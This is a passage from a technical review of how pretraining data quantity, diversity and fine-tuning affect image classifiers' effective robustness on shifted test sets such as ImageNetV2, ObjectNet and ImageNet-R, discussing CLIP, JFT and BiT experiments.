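| JFT ViT-H/14 | Fine-tuned | 85.4 | 77.6 | +1.8 | 69.8 |
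| JFT ViT-H/14 | Averaged, α = 0.5 | 82.9 | 75.4 | +3.0 | 72.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy on the shifted sets by almost 5 points, mostly through losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but raised the JFT network's average by 4.5 points. Fine-tuning therefore still helps the JFT network on most new images, even though it lowers ρ.

Averaging also helped CLIP more than it helped the JFT network. With α = 0.5, CLIP did better than its fine-tuned version on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets, while the JFT network lost 2.5 points on ImageNet. With α = 0.8, the JFT network stayed within 0.2 points of its fine-tuned version on ImageNet and gained an average of 2.2 points on the shifted sets. Almost none of that gain can have come from ImageNetV2, where the best α raised accuracy only from 77.6% to 77.8%. The best accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A were 4.4 and 5.8 points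 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Weight averaging is more accurate than choosing at random between the two models' answers, though a random choice would also lie above the curved trend. For the JFT network, averaging gives 82.9% on ImageNet and 75.4% on ImageNetV2, while choosing at random with equal odds would give 79.2% and 71.9%.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried gentler fine-tuning on a smaller CLIP model. Lower learning rates, fewer passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the original weights all gave a worse trade-off than averaging, though a running average of the weights during training could match it. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart differed by as much as 8 points under shift, so at least for CLIP, ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor guide to how to fine-tune. Andreassen and colleagues had found that the learning rate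 had little effect, but they had varied it on CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports a further 2-point gain under shift over weight averaging for the same large CLIP model. Its method trains small added modules called adapters instead of all the weights.

One could also skip fine-tuning and make zero-shot models more accurate. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) fits a curve to CLIP and similar models and extrapolates that about 91% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet would bring "ideal robustness". JFT networks with a class map are far from that level. ViT-22B has several times as many parameters as ViT-e/14 but is only 1.8 points more accurate zero-shot, perhaps partly because errors in the map limit the accuracy of any network.

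Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, used seven methods to fine-tune a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They trained it on one type of image from the DomainNet collection, such as clip art, and tested it on the other types as fine-tuning progressed. Accuracy on the unseen types rose and then levelled off, with only a slight decline after convergence, so they found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to such shifts. This is consistent with the fading of ρ, because Li and colleagues measured plain accuracy, which also kept rising in the experiments of Andreassen and colleagues.

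Their results do complicate the advice on how much of a network to train. Training only the last layer gave the lowest average accuracy on unseen types of image, 61%, and training the whole network gave the highest, 73%. Wortsman and colleagues found the opposite for the large CLIP model. Its accuracy under shift was 72.6% after training only the last layer and 68.6% after training the whole network. CLIP was already accurate on the shifted images before fine-tuning, so it had more accuracy to lose when all its weights changed.

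## Whether more images help

Networks with a high ρ were usually trained on more images than standard models, but also on different ones. To isolate the effect of quantity, researchers have to vary the number of images taken from the same source and change nothing else. The already trained models in the testbed don't allow this comparison, but a few experiments come close.

### Fewer images than ImageNet has

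In one experiment, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the images in the standard ImageNet training set. The full set has about 1.28 million images, so the smallest subset had about 40,000, or 40 per class. Networks trained on more images were more accurate, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not improve.

In the other experiment, they cut the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125, and tested all the networks on the same 125 classes. The networks therefore differed in how many other classes they had learned. This too changed accuracy but not ρ.

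Both results fit the toy model of Recht and colleagues, in which a single number, skill, describes each classifier. More images of the same kind seem to make a network more skilled without changing which photographs are hard for it.

The experiments could easily have missed a small effect, though. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class, so a test on 125 classes uses only 1,250 images. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points and the 95% margin is 2.7 points, which is more than the one or two points at issue. Testing all the networks on the same images reduces the uncertainty in comparing them, but probably not enough to make a one-point effect obvious. The experiment on the number of images is more reliable because it used all 10,000 test images, for a margin of about one point per network. An effect of quantity should also have appeared as a steady drift across its five subsets.

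Taori and colleagues have two reservations. First, they chose the images and classes at random, so each subset was a smaller version of the same dataset, whereas enlarging a dataset in practice often adds new kinds of images. Second, all the subsets were smaller than ImageNet. Extra images might start to raise ρ only once a network is close to the highest accuracy it can reach on the original test set, and these experiments would have missed that. This matters because the pretraining datasets in the testbed are mostly ten to several hundred times as large as ImageNet.

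### From 1 million to 13 million images

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, started with a dataset the size of the largest of those subsets. They pretrained networks on 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 or 13 million images from ImageNet-21k. For each dataset size, they tried five training lengths, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They used a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and has layers three times as wide, and repeated the experiment with JFT subsets of the same sizes. They then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet using BiT's recipe.

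Varying the number of steps separately is important because a larger dataset needs more steps for the same number of passes. Each step processes 1,024 images, so the shortest training run covers about 115 million images, counting repeats. That is 90 passes through the smallest dataset but only nine through the largest.

The results are relative reductions in error, compared with the network that had the fewest images and the fewest steps. A reduction of 20% could mean, for example, that the error fell from 40% to 32%. These are the values for the ResNet-101x3 on ImageNetV2, after pretraining on ImageNet-21k:

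| Training steps | 1.28 million images | 5.2 million images | 13 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | 0 | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| 457,000 | 1.9% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| 1,120,000 | −4.9% | 20.1% | 32.3% |

More images helped even without more training. With the shortest training, increasing the dataset from 1.28 million to 13 million images cut the error by 25.7%. Longer training on the smallest dataset eventually made the network worse, which Djolonga and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

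How much each doubling of the dataset helps also depends on the length of training. With 112,000 steps, each doubling up to 5.2 million images cuts the error by about 11%, and each doubling after that by about 5%. With 1.12 million steps, the figures are 13% and 12%, so the benefit hardly shrinks. Andreassen and colleagues suspected that a fixed number of steps caused the plateau in their experiment with random fractions of JFT, and these results make that more plausible.

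From the smallest setting to the largest, the ResNet-101x3's error fell by 25.4% on ObjectNet, 31.6% on ImageNet-A and 38.7% on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C. It fell least on the YouTube video frames, by 16.8% for single frames. Djolonga and colleagues summarise these results as relative reductions of 20–30%.

The benefit of more images also depends on network size. After the longest training on 1.28 million images from ImageNet-21k, the ResNet-101x3 was no better on ImageNetV2 than the ResNet-50. With 13 million images, its error was 18.0% lower than the ResNet-50's. The next table shows how much each network gained between the smallest and the largest setting. Djolonga and colleagues give two of the rows directly, and the other two follow from the reductions they report for switching between the networks.

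| Network and source | ImageNetV2 error | ObjectNet error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k (calculated) | −26% | −15% |
| ResNet-101x3, ImageNet-21k | −32% | −25% |
| ResNet-50, JFT | −30% | −22% |
| ResNet-101x3, JFT (calculated) | −38% | −29% |

With either source, the larger network gains more from the same increase in images and steps. The gains are also larger with JFT, but each row has its own starting point, so larger gains do not mean that the JFT networks ended up more accurate.

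### What the accuracy trend predicts for these gains

A 32% lower error on ImageNetV2 is a large gain in relative robustness, τ, but we can infer little about effective robustness, ρ, without knowing how much the error on ImageNet fell. Djolonga and colleagues themselves found that ImageNet accuracy explains 75.2% of the variance in robustness scores across 39 models.

They do not report ImageNet errors for this experiment, but they write that larger datasets and networks improve ImageNet accuracy "only marginally". If that was true here, ρ must have risen a lot. One network in the testbed allows a rough check of this.

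That network is BiT-M R101x3, a ResNet-101x3 pretrained on all of ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned with the BiT recipe. It should be close to the network at the largest setting. In Taori and colleagues' list, it scores 84.78% on ImageNet and has a ρ of −1.35, the lowest of all 30 models with extra data. The pretraining settings may differ, but the two sources give similar error reductions on ImageNetV2. In the testbed, the R101x3 has about 16% less error than the BiT-M R50x1, close to the 18.0% reduction in the experiment.

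The rest is arithmetic with the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues:

1. The line predicts 74.9% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 84.78% on ImageNet. With a ρ of −1.35, the network scored about 73.6%, for an error of 26.4%.
2. If this error is 32.3% lower than at the smallest setting, the error there was 26.4 / 0.677 ≈ 39.0%, for an accuracy of about 61.0%.
3. A standard model with 61.0% on ImageNetV2 would score about 73.4% on ImageNet.

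The ImageNet accuracy of the network at the smallest setting is unknown, but one can work out what different values would imply.

| ImageNet accuracy at the smallest setting (assumed) | ρ at the smallest setting | Change in ρ by the largest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | +3.7 | −5.1 |
| 73.4% | 0 | −1.4 |
| 74.6% | −1.35 | 0 |
| 80.0% | −7.8 | +6.4 |

ρ could have risen only if the network trained on the fewest images started more than 1.35 points below the trend. No other network in the testbed with more than 76% ImageNet accuracy is that far below it. If ImageNet accuracy rose by less than five points, as in the last row, ρ must have started at −7.8, which is hard to believe. It is much more likely that ImageNet accuracy rose by about ten points and the network moved roughly along the trend.

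In the row where ρ stays the same, the error falls by 40% on ImageNet, from 25.4% to 15.2%, but by only 32% on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The remark about marginal gains may still be right for networks that are already very accurate, which have little room left to improve on ImageNet.

This estimate answers part of Taori and colleagues' second reservation. With ImageNet-21k as the source, ρ shows no sign of starting to rise between 1.28 and 13 million images. This result applies only to fine-tuned networks, because fine-tuning could have removed an earlier gain. The JFT subsets have no equivalent check, since the testbed has no BiT network pretrained on 13 million JFT images.

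### Do more images change which photographs are hard?

In another experiment, Djolonga and colleagues examined more directly what a network learns from additional images. They cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 natural backgrounds, changing the size, position or rotation of each object. The resulting synthetic test set, SI-Score, contains 611,608 images. For each position, they divided a network's accuracy by its accuracy at the positions where it did best. They made similar comparisons for rotation and size.

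Networks pretrained on more images lost less accuracy when an object was near the edge of the image, rotated or small. The improvement was greatest for objects covering 10–20% of the image. The effect was stronger in the ResNet-101x3 than in the ResNet-50. A network that loses less accuracy on unusual positions could well rise above the trend on a test set such as ObjectNet, where people photographed objects in unusual poses.

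But ratios of accuracies also move closer to 1 when a network gets better at everything. For example, a network might recognise 70% of objects in the centre of the image and 50% near the edge, a ratio of 0.71. If both accuracies rise by one unit on the logit scale, which is the scale used for the trend, they become 86% and 73%, and the ratio is 0.85. The network appears much less sensitive to position, although it improved equally at both positions on that scale. A fairer test would compare the accuracies on the logit scale. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence that the additional images did more than make the networks more accurate.

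### Hundreds of millions and billions of images

Beyond 13 million images, the evidence comes from separate models again, and the source usually changes with the size of the dataset.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers (ViTs) with BiT's ResNets after pretraining on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M. They fine-tuned all the networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The size of the pretraining dataset had a large effect on the ViTs. ViTs pretrained only on ImageNet did worse than ResNets of similar size, and making them larger did not help. When pretrained on JFT, they did better than the ResNets on all three test sets, and larger ViTs did better than smaller ones.

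These are again gains in plain accuracy. The ViTs also overtook the ResNets on the ordinary ImageNet test, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that ImageNet accuracy generally predicts which networks do better on the other test sets. Among the JFT networks, error fell with network size at a similar rate on all the test sets, including ImageNet, much as it would if the networks were moving along an accuracy trend. Bhojanapalli and colleagues add that the ImageNet-A result may overstate the ViTs' advantage, because its images were selected using a ResNet-50 and could be harder for ResNets in particular.

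The most useful comparison for ρ on ImageNetV2 is between BiT networks of the same architecture. The R152x4 pretrained on ImageNet-21k has a ρ of −0.31 after fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues report that the JFT version's effective robustness vanishes by the end of fine-tuning, which puts it close to the trend too. JFT has about 20 times as many images as ImageNet-21k, yet the two networks finish about 0.3 points apart, which is within the usual scatter of standard models.

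JFT has grown since then, so we can compare models trained on different amounts of data from roughly the same source. The ViT-H/14 that Wortsman and colleagues tested was trained on JFT-300M, while ViT-22B was trained on a version with about 4 billion images. ViT-22B had about 13 times as many training images and about 35 times as many parameters. The values of ρ below come from the logit line.

| Network | JFT images | ImageNet after fine-tuning (%) | ρ with a class map | ρ after fine-tuning |
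|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 300 million | 85.4 | +5.7 | +1.8 |
| ViT-22B | about 4 billion | 90.6 | +5.6 | +1.2 |

ViT-22B is far more accurate on ImageNetV2 (84.4% compared with 77.6%), but it is no further above the trend. The 0.6-point drop in ρ after fine-tuning should not count as a loss either, because the sampling error of each score is nearly as large and the predicted drop is smaller for a more accurate model. The fine-tuned ViT-H/14 avoids 19% of its predicted drop, and the fine-tuned ViT-22B avoids 16%. With a class map, they avoid 45% and 48%, respectively.

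The two networks also differ in their class maps and fine-tuning recipes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images. Still, if ρ grew steadily with that number, we would expect to see a difference after a thirteenfold increase. ρ varies more among networks trained on the 300 million images than it does between these two. For example, the ResNet-101 of Sun and colleagues has a ρ of −0.23, two points below ViT-H/14.

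The ρ of ViT-22B also depends heavily on extrapolation, since its ImageNet accuracy is almost eight points above that of any standard model used to fit the logit line. If the true slope were 0.02 higher or lower, with the line held in place at 75% ImageNet accuracy, the prediction would move by 0.3 points, a quarter of the measured ρ. The raw-percentage line of Recht and colleagues would give ViT-22B a ρ of 4.0, which could look like proof that training on billions of images improves robustness. Measuring ρ reliably at this level would require standard models with about 90% ImageNet accuracy, and none in the testbed reaches 85%.

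ObjectNet leaves more room for accuracy to improve, but differences in image resolution can distort comparisons between large networks on it. Djolonga and colleagues found that choosing a better test resolution, with no other change, often raised accuracy substantially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but made little difference on ImageNetV2. A newer network that processes larger images can therefore score higher on ObjectNet for reasons unrelated to its pretraining data.

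## Whether more diverse images and labels help

Taori and colleagues describe training on more diverse data as the only intervention in their testbed that improves robustness on several natural shifts. They did not measure diversity, though, and a dataset can be more diverse than another in at least four ways:

- It has more classes, for example kites as well as dogs.
- It has finer labels for the same photographs, such as "Irish wolfhound" instead of "dog".
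- It has more visual styles, such as sketches and paintings as well as photographs.
- It draws on more sources, such as Flickr, Wikipedia and online shops.

A dataset with more diverse labels does not always have more diverse images. JFT has about twelve times as many label categories as the smaller Instagram set and draws on the whole web rather than a single platform, but it is not necessarily more diverse in visual style.

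### From quantity to diversity

The case for diversity is an argument by elimination:

1. Some models trained on extra data have a clearly positive ρ.
2. Extra images drawn at random from one source do not raise ρ.
3. So the gain comes from the kind of extra data, not from the amount.
4. The datasets that helped are more diverse than ImageNet, so diversity is what raises ρ.

The testbed supports the claim that some models with extra data beat the trend, although most of the clear cases learned from Instagram images.

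The first evidence that random extra images do not help came from subsets of ImageNet, which has only 1.28 million images. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested a much larger range by training CLIP models on 10, 50 or 100 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection, with the same amount of training for each. They tested the models zero-shot on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. On both, the accuracy trend was above that of models trained only on ImageNet, but it was roughly the same for all three sizes, so using ten times as many LAION images did not raise ρ.

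The models above the trend in the testbed also differ from the others in many ways besides their data, so comparing them doesn't establish that the kind of data matters.

The inference from "the kind of data matters" to "diversity matters" is the weakest step, because datasets also differ in label quality and in how closely their images resemble the test images. Taori and colleagues suggest that label diversity or label quality might explain why the JFT ResNet-101 shows no gain, but they don't choose between the two. The number of label categories, at least, does not predict ρ. The BiT-M networks and the JFT ResNet-101 learned far more categories than the hashtag-trained networks but have a lower ρ.

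### The JFT and BiT exceptions

Other networks pretrained on JFT do better than the ResNet-101. ViT-H/14, for example, stays well above the trend even after fine-tuning. Because both networks learned from JFT, neither the dataset's noisy labels nor its diversity can explain the difference between them.

The training recipe is a more likely explanation, since Sun and colleagues cut pretraining short. Their pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.7 points, so the extra images may also have taught the network little that helps on ImageNetV2. The ResNet-101 is also much smaller than ViT-H/14, and small networks gain less from large datasets.

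The ImageNet-21k results are puzzling because all the BiT-M networks lie below the trend, while the ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes has the highest ρ in the testbed. BiT-M had about twice as many classes, so a lack of classes does not explain its lower ρ. The recipes differ in several ways, including BiT's replacement for batch normalisation. The five BiT-M networks also differ in ρ by up to a point, although they share a dataset and a recipe. The best baseline for them would be BiT-S, which has the same recipe but was trained only on standard ImageNet. If BiT-S were two points below the trend, ImageNet-21k would still have helped BiT-M.

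Fine-tuning may also explain part of the contrast. The two networks with the highest ρ, the ResNet-152 and BN-Inception, are less accurate on ImageNet than their ordinary versions, as one would expect if they had little or no fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes. The BiT-M networks had been fine-tuned, which usually lowers ρ. This explanation is only a guess based on the accuracies, but if it is right, the contrast has little to do with diversity.

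Test resolution probably matters less. The higher-resolution FixResNeXt versions of the largest hashtag-trained network have a ρ only about 0.3 points lower than the original's, too little to explain the gap between the Instagram and BiT-M networks.

### Changing one property at a time

Ramanujan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by building their own pretraining datasets and changing one property at a time. They fine-tuned the networks on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs covering 182 species, taken by automatic cameras. The ordinary test images come from the same cameras as the 129,809 training images but were taken on different days. The shifted test images come from other cameras, with different backgrounds. Because some animals are rare, the score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally.

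Ramanujan and colleagues chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining makes a large difference there. Networks pretrained on ImageNet lie on a higher trend line than networks trained only on iWildCam. For each pretraining dataset, Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned several architectures and compared the resulting trend with these two lines.

| Property of the pretraining data | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
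|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random subsets of ImageNet, from 5,000 images upwards | Higher with more images |
| Number of classes, total images fixed | Four times the classes, or four times the images per class | None |
| Fineness of labels | 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Slightly lower at 232, lower again at 17 |
| Variety within classes, total images fixed | 4, 8 or 12 kinds of thing in each of 16 broad classes | None |
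| Subject | 400 animal classes or 600 object classes, about 600,000 images each | None |
| Source | ImageNet or iNaturalist (photographs of living things) | None |

Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth the size of the iWildCam training set, still gave a clear improvement over training from scratch, but pretraining on 5,000 gave none. With the total fixed at either 60,000 or 300,000 images, having more classes with fewer images in each made no difference. A network pretrained only on pictures of objects such as furniture and vehicles was as robust on wildlife as one pretrained on animals, though it scored slightly lower overall.

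From these results, Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that quantity matters most. There are two reasons to read this conclusion narrowly.

Each network made 90 pretraining passes through its dataset, so one with 25,000 images processed about 2.3 million images, counting repeats, while one with the full ImageNet processed about 115 million. Networks with smaller datasets therefore also got much less training, which could explain some of the apparent effect of the number of images.

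The other is that even their less diverse datasets were quite diverse. A random quarter of ImageNet's classes still includes animals, vehicles and food, and the broad class "garment" still includes very different clothes when it has four subclasses instead of twelve. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that more variety stops helping beyond a certain level. In support of this, pretraining on computer-generated fractals helped far less than pretraining on the same number of photographs, though it was still better than no pretraining. Photograph-like images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion were as good as real ones at 150,000 images and slightly worse at 1.2 million. They noticed that the generated objects were more centred and less cluttered than those in ImageNet, so adding more of these images may bring little new variety.

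On iWildCam, more pretraining data also helps only up to a point. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, so neither the larger number nor the greater variety of web images made them more robust.

More pretraining images raised ρ on iWildCam but not in the ImageNet subset experiments of Taori and colleagues. The networks in those experiments trained only on the subset. The iWildCam networks always trained on the full set of wildlife photographs as well, so a larger pretraining set also changed the mix of data from almost entirely camera-trap images to mostly ordinary photographs. The effect of quantity on iWildCam may therefore come partly from adding a second source.

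The findings also depend on the target task. Ramanujan and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on DomainNet. Pretraining on ImageNet did not change the trend for most pairs of image styles, but it improved robustness when they fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 coarser ones removed almost all of this gain, whereas on iWildCam it had made only a slight difference. Subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images all gave about the same gain, which was much smaller than the gain from the full ImageNet.

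### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP is robust to natural distribution shifts. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match each image with its own caption rather than with others.

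The effect of captions is hard to isolate because datasets with captions usually contain different images from datasets with class labels. Fang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-Captions, which has captions and class labels for the same images. They started from the web addresses of the 14 million images in the full ImageNet and kept the 642,147 that came from Flickr and belonged to the 1,000 standard classes. Matching these against the standard training set and removing profane text left 463,622. They retrieved the title, description and tags that the Flickr user had written for each image. This text includes the name of the image's ImageNet class for 94% of the images.

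They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on the captions, and the same image network on the class labels. Both followed roughly the same accuracy trends. The CLIP model with the fullest captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues' logit line predicts 23.0%, so ρ is about 1 point, compared with almost 6 for OpenAI's best CLIP model. Some standard models with low accuracy also reach a ρ of 1 point. Starting from OpenAI's CLIP text network, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not ρ.

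A second experiment used images that do make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained without text on about 15 million YFCC images. They then trained it further on the 1.7 million of those images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. A network can therefore be about as robust as CLIP without a language model, as long as it learns from the same images.

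Prompts and the contrastive loss had little effect on effective robustness (ρ). In over a hundred tests with different prompts, ρ rose only when accuracy fell, and by about as much as it would if random guesses were mixed into the model's predictions. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanations are the size of the training set and the kind of images in it. Fang and colleagues ruled out size by citing earlier experiments with random subsets, but those subsets were far smaller than CLIP's 400 million images. The later LAION experiment strengthens the case against size, though it used at most 100 million images.

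"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" provides good support for its conclusion that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. It also describes that distribution as more diverse, but its experiments did not vary or measure diversity. The YFCC and ImageNet-Captions images all come from Flickr, so a wider range of websites cannot explain the difference between them. The datasets differ in how people selected the images: ImageNet's creators searched for particular classes and had people check the results, while YFCC contains a much less filtered range of what users uploaded. YFCC may well be more varied as a result, but it also differs in label quality and in how its photographs are usually composed.

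*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, a survey of published models, suggests that robustness comes from captions rather than from more diverse images and labels. It defines a robust model as one that scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shift.

Only BASIC, ALIGN and CLIP qualify in this 2022 meta-analysis, and each learned from at least 400 million image-text pairs. But the definition also excludes models whose features were trained further on ImageNet, as those of most large models without captions had been. The later ViT-22B, which learned from JFT's categories instead of captions, keeps 92% of its ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2 when used with a class map and no fine-tuning.

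### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several data sources beats using one in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on six sources of image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images from unspecified web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock (stock photographs) and WIT (from Wikipedia). Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million pairs.

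No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the other three sources on ImageNet-R. All six sources gave the same trend on ImageNetV2.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The trend for the mixture lay between the trends for 15 million pairs from either source alone, and it stayed there when they used all 30 million pairs. Varying the proportions moved the trend smoothly from one source's to the other's. Mixing the sources therefore gave lower effective robustness than using the better source alone. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave about the same trend as a single model trained on the mixture.

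They explain this with a simple mathematical model. Each image is a list of numbers made up of a pattern and random noise, and the sign of the pattern gives the class. A linear classifier learns an approximate version of the training pattern $\theta$. If the two test sets have patterns $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how clearly these stand out from the noise, then for large datasets

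$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{s_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{s_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit and each cosine measures how similar the training pattern is to a test pattern. The number of training images affects both accuracies but cancels out of the slope. More images from the same source move a model along the line, while a different source can change the line.

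Training on a mixture replaces $\theta$ with a weighted average of the two sources' patterns. Suppose one source matches the original test set with a strength of 1.0 and the shifted one with a strength of 0.6, while the other source's strengths are 1.0 and 0.9. An equal mixture has strengths of 1.0 and 0.75, so its slope is between those of the two sources. In this model, a mixture is never more robust than its better source. Real networks can learn separate features for different kinds of images, so mixing may not always dilute their robustness.

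The formula also allows a less flattering explanation of high effective robustness. The slope rises if the training images resemble the shifted test set more, but also if they resemble the original test set less. Models trained on ImageNet may have an advantage on ImageNet's own test images that models trained on any of the six web sources lack. This would explain why sources as different as Wikipedia and Reddit give the same trend on ImageNetV2, and why fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers ρ. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

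### Visual styles and new combinations

The clearest evidence that diversity helps comes from experiments on visual style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs together with clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple line drawings from DomainNet. They kept the datasets similar in size and tested every model on sketches of the same classes.

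| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches only of classes that are not possible answers in the test | 36.9 |
| Photographs and all five other styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

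Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy by more than 10 points, even though the model had never trained on DomainNet's sketches. Adding sketches of other classes did not help if those classes were possible answers in the test. The model may have learned that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Ordinary classifiers trained on class labels also became more robust with more styles, but they remained less robust than CLIP.

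More styles do not always help. A model recognised about half of the simple line drawings from classes it had seen in that style, but 1.7% of those from other classes. Some of the added styles slightly lowered accuracy on the test style, so the choice of styles matters as well as their number.

These results concern renditions, and the benefit may not extend to new photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images with renditions filtered out. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on a normal mixture, but its effective robustness on natural photographs was similar.

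More recent controlled studies have tested new combinations of familiar properties, such as a known shape in a colour it never had in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of images separately from the variety of concepts and combinations, and found that the gains came from variety. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), less varied training data raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested driving models, with mixed results. Training in two environments instead of one raised accuracy in an unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but training in three lowered it in another setting from 99.1% to 94.1%. All three studies differ considerably from pretraining on web photographs,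 and none tested ImageNetV2.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Fang and colleagues found that the kind of data matters and considered the number of images irrelevant, while Ramanujan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Much of the conflict disappears when we compare results from the same setting.

| Setting | More images from one source | A different source |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning, tested on ImageNet's shifted versions | No clear change from 10 to 100 million | No change on ImageNetV2 among six web sources, but large changes on other test sets |
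| Networks fine-tuned on iWildCam | Improvement from 5,000 images up to the full ImageNet | No change among sources of photographs, but a loss with fractals |

Ramanujan and colleagues tested models with and without fine-tuning, and their results differed between the two. The number of images mattered after fine-tuning on iWildCam, but not for CLIP models without fine-tuning. Conversely, YFCC and LAION gave different trends on several ImageNet shifts without fine-tuning, but the same trend after fine-tuning on iWildCam.

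Fine-tuning is probably one reason, since it gives all the networks a large amount of identical training. It cannot be the only one, because the two settings also cover different ranges of dataset size and image style. A set of 5,000 images may be too small for a network to learn generally useful features, whereas 10 million is probably enough. Ramanujan and colleagues also did not compare sources that differ in style as much as sketches and photographs do, except for fractals, which did make a difference.

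The target task matters as well. iWildCam requires a network to ignore unfamiliar backgrounds, and photographs of almost anything may help with that. Recognising a sketch requires features that do not depend on texture, which a network may not learn from ordinary photographs. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) summarises a similar finding by Hammoud and colleagues, that more diverse pretraining data helped self-supervised models only when the data closely matched the target task.

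For the one- or two-point gains on ImageNetV2, the most relevant experiment would be to pretrain the same network on equally large datasets that differ only in diversity, then fine-tune it on ImageNet. None of these studies did that. The closest comparison is between the testbed's SWSL networks, which used Instagram images, and its SSL networks, which used Flickr images. The SWSL networks have a ρ about 0.7 points higher. The number of classes and the fineness of the labels can't explain this difference, because both sets of networks learned the same 1,000 classes from a teacher's labels. The Instagram images may be more varied, but the number of images and the teachers also differ.

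## Robustness or familiarity with the test images

Pretraining on Instagram images may help a network classify new pictures because the images are varied, or because some look like the test images. The distinction matters most for ImageNet-R, because Instagram contains renditions such as drawings, which ImageNet's creators excluded. If a network has trained on thousands of drawings of dogs, a test with drawings of dogs is hardly a distribution shift for it, and a high score is poor evidence that it can handle unfamiliar images.

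### Renditions in the Instagram data

Hendrycks and colleagues raised this objection to the largest gain in their own results. Hashtag pretraining cut the error of a ResNeXt-101 32x8d on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. They report this as an improvement of 37.5%, but the error rates in their table differ by 33.3 points. On ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, the error fell from 6.2% to 4.1%. The gap between photographs and renditions shrank from 51.3 to 20.1 points, far more than with any other method they tested.

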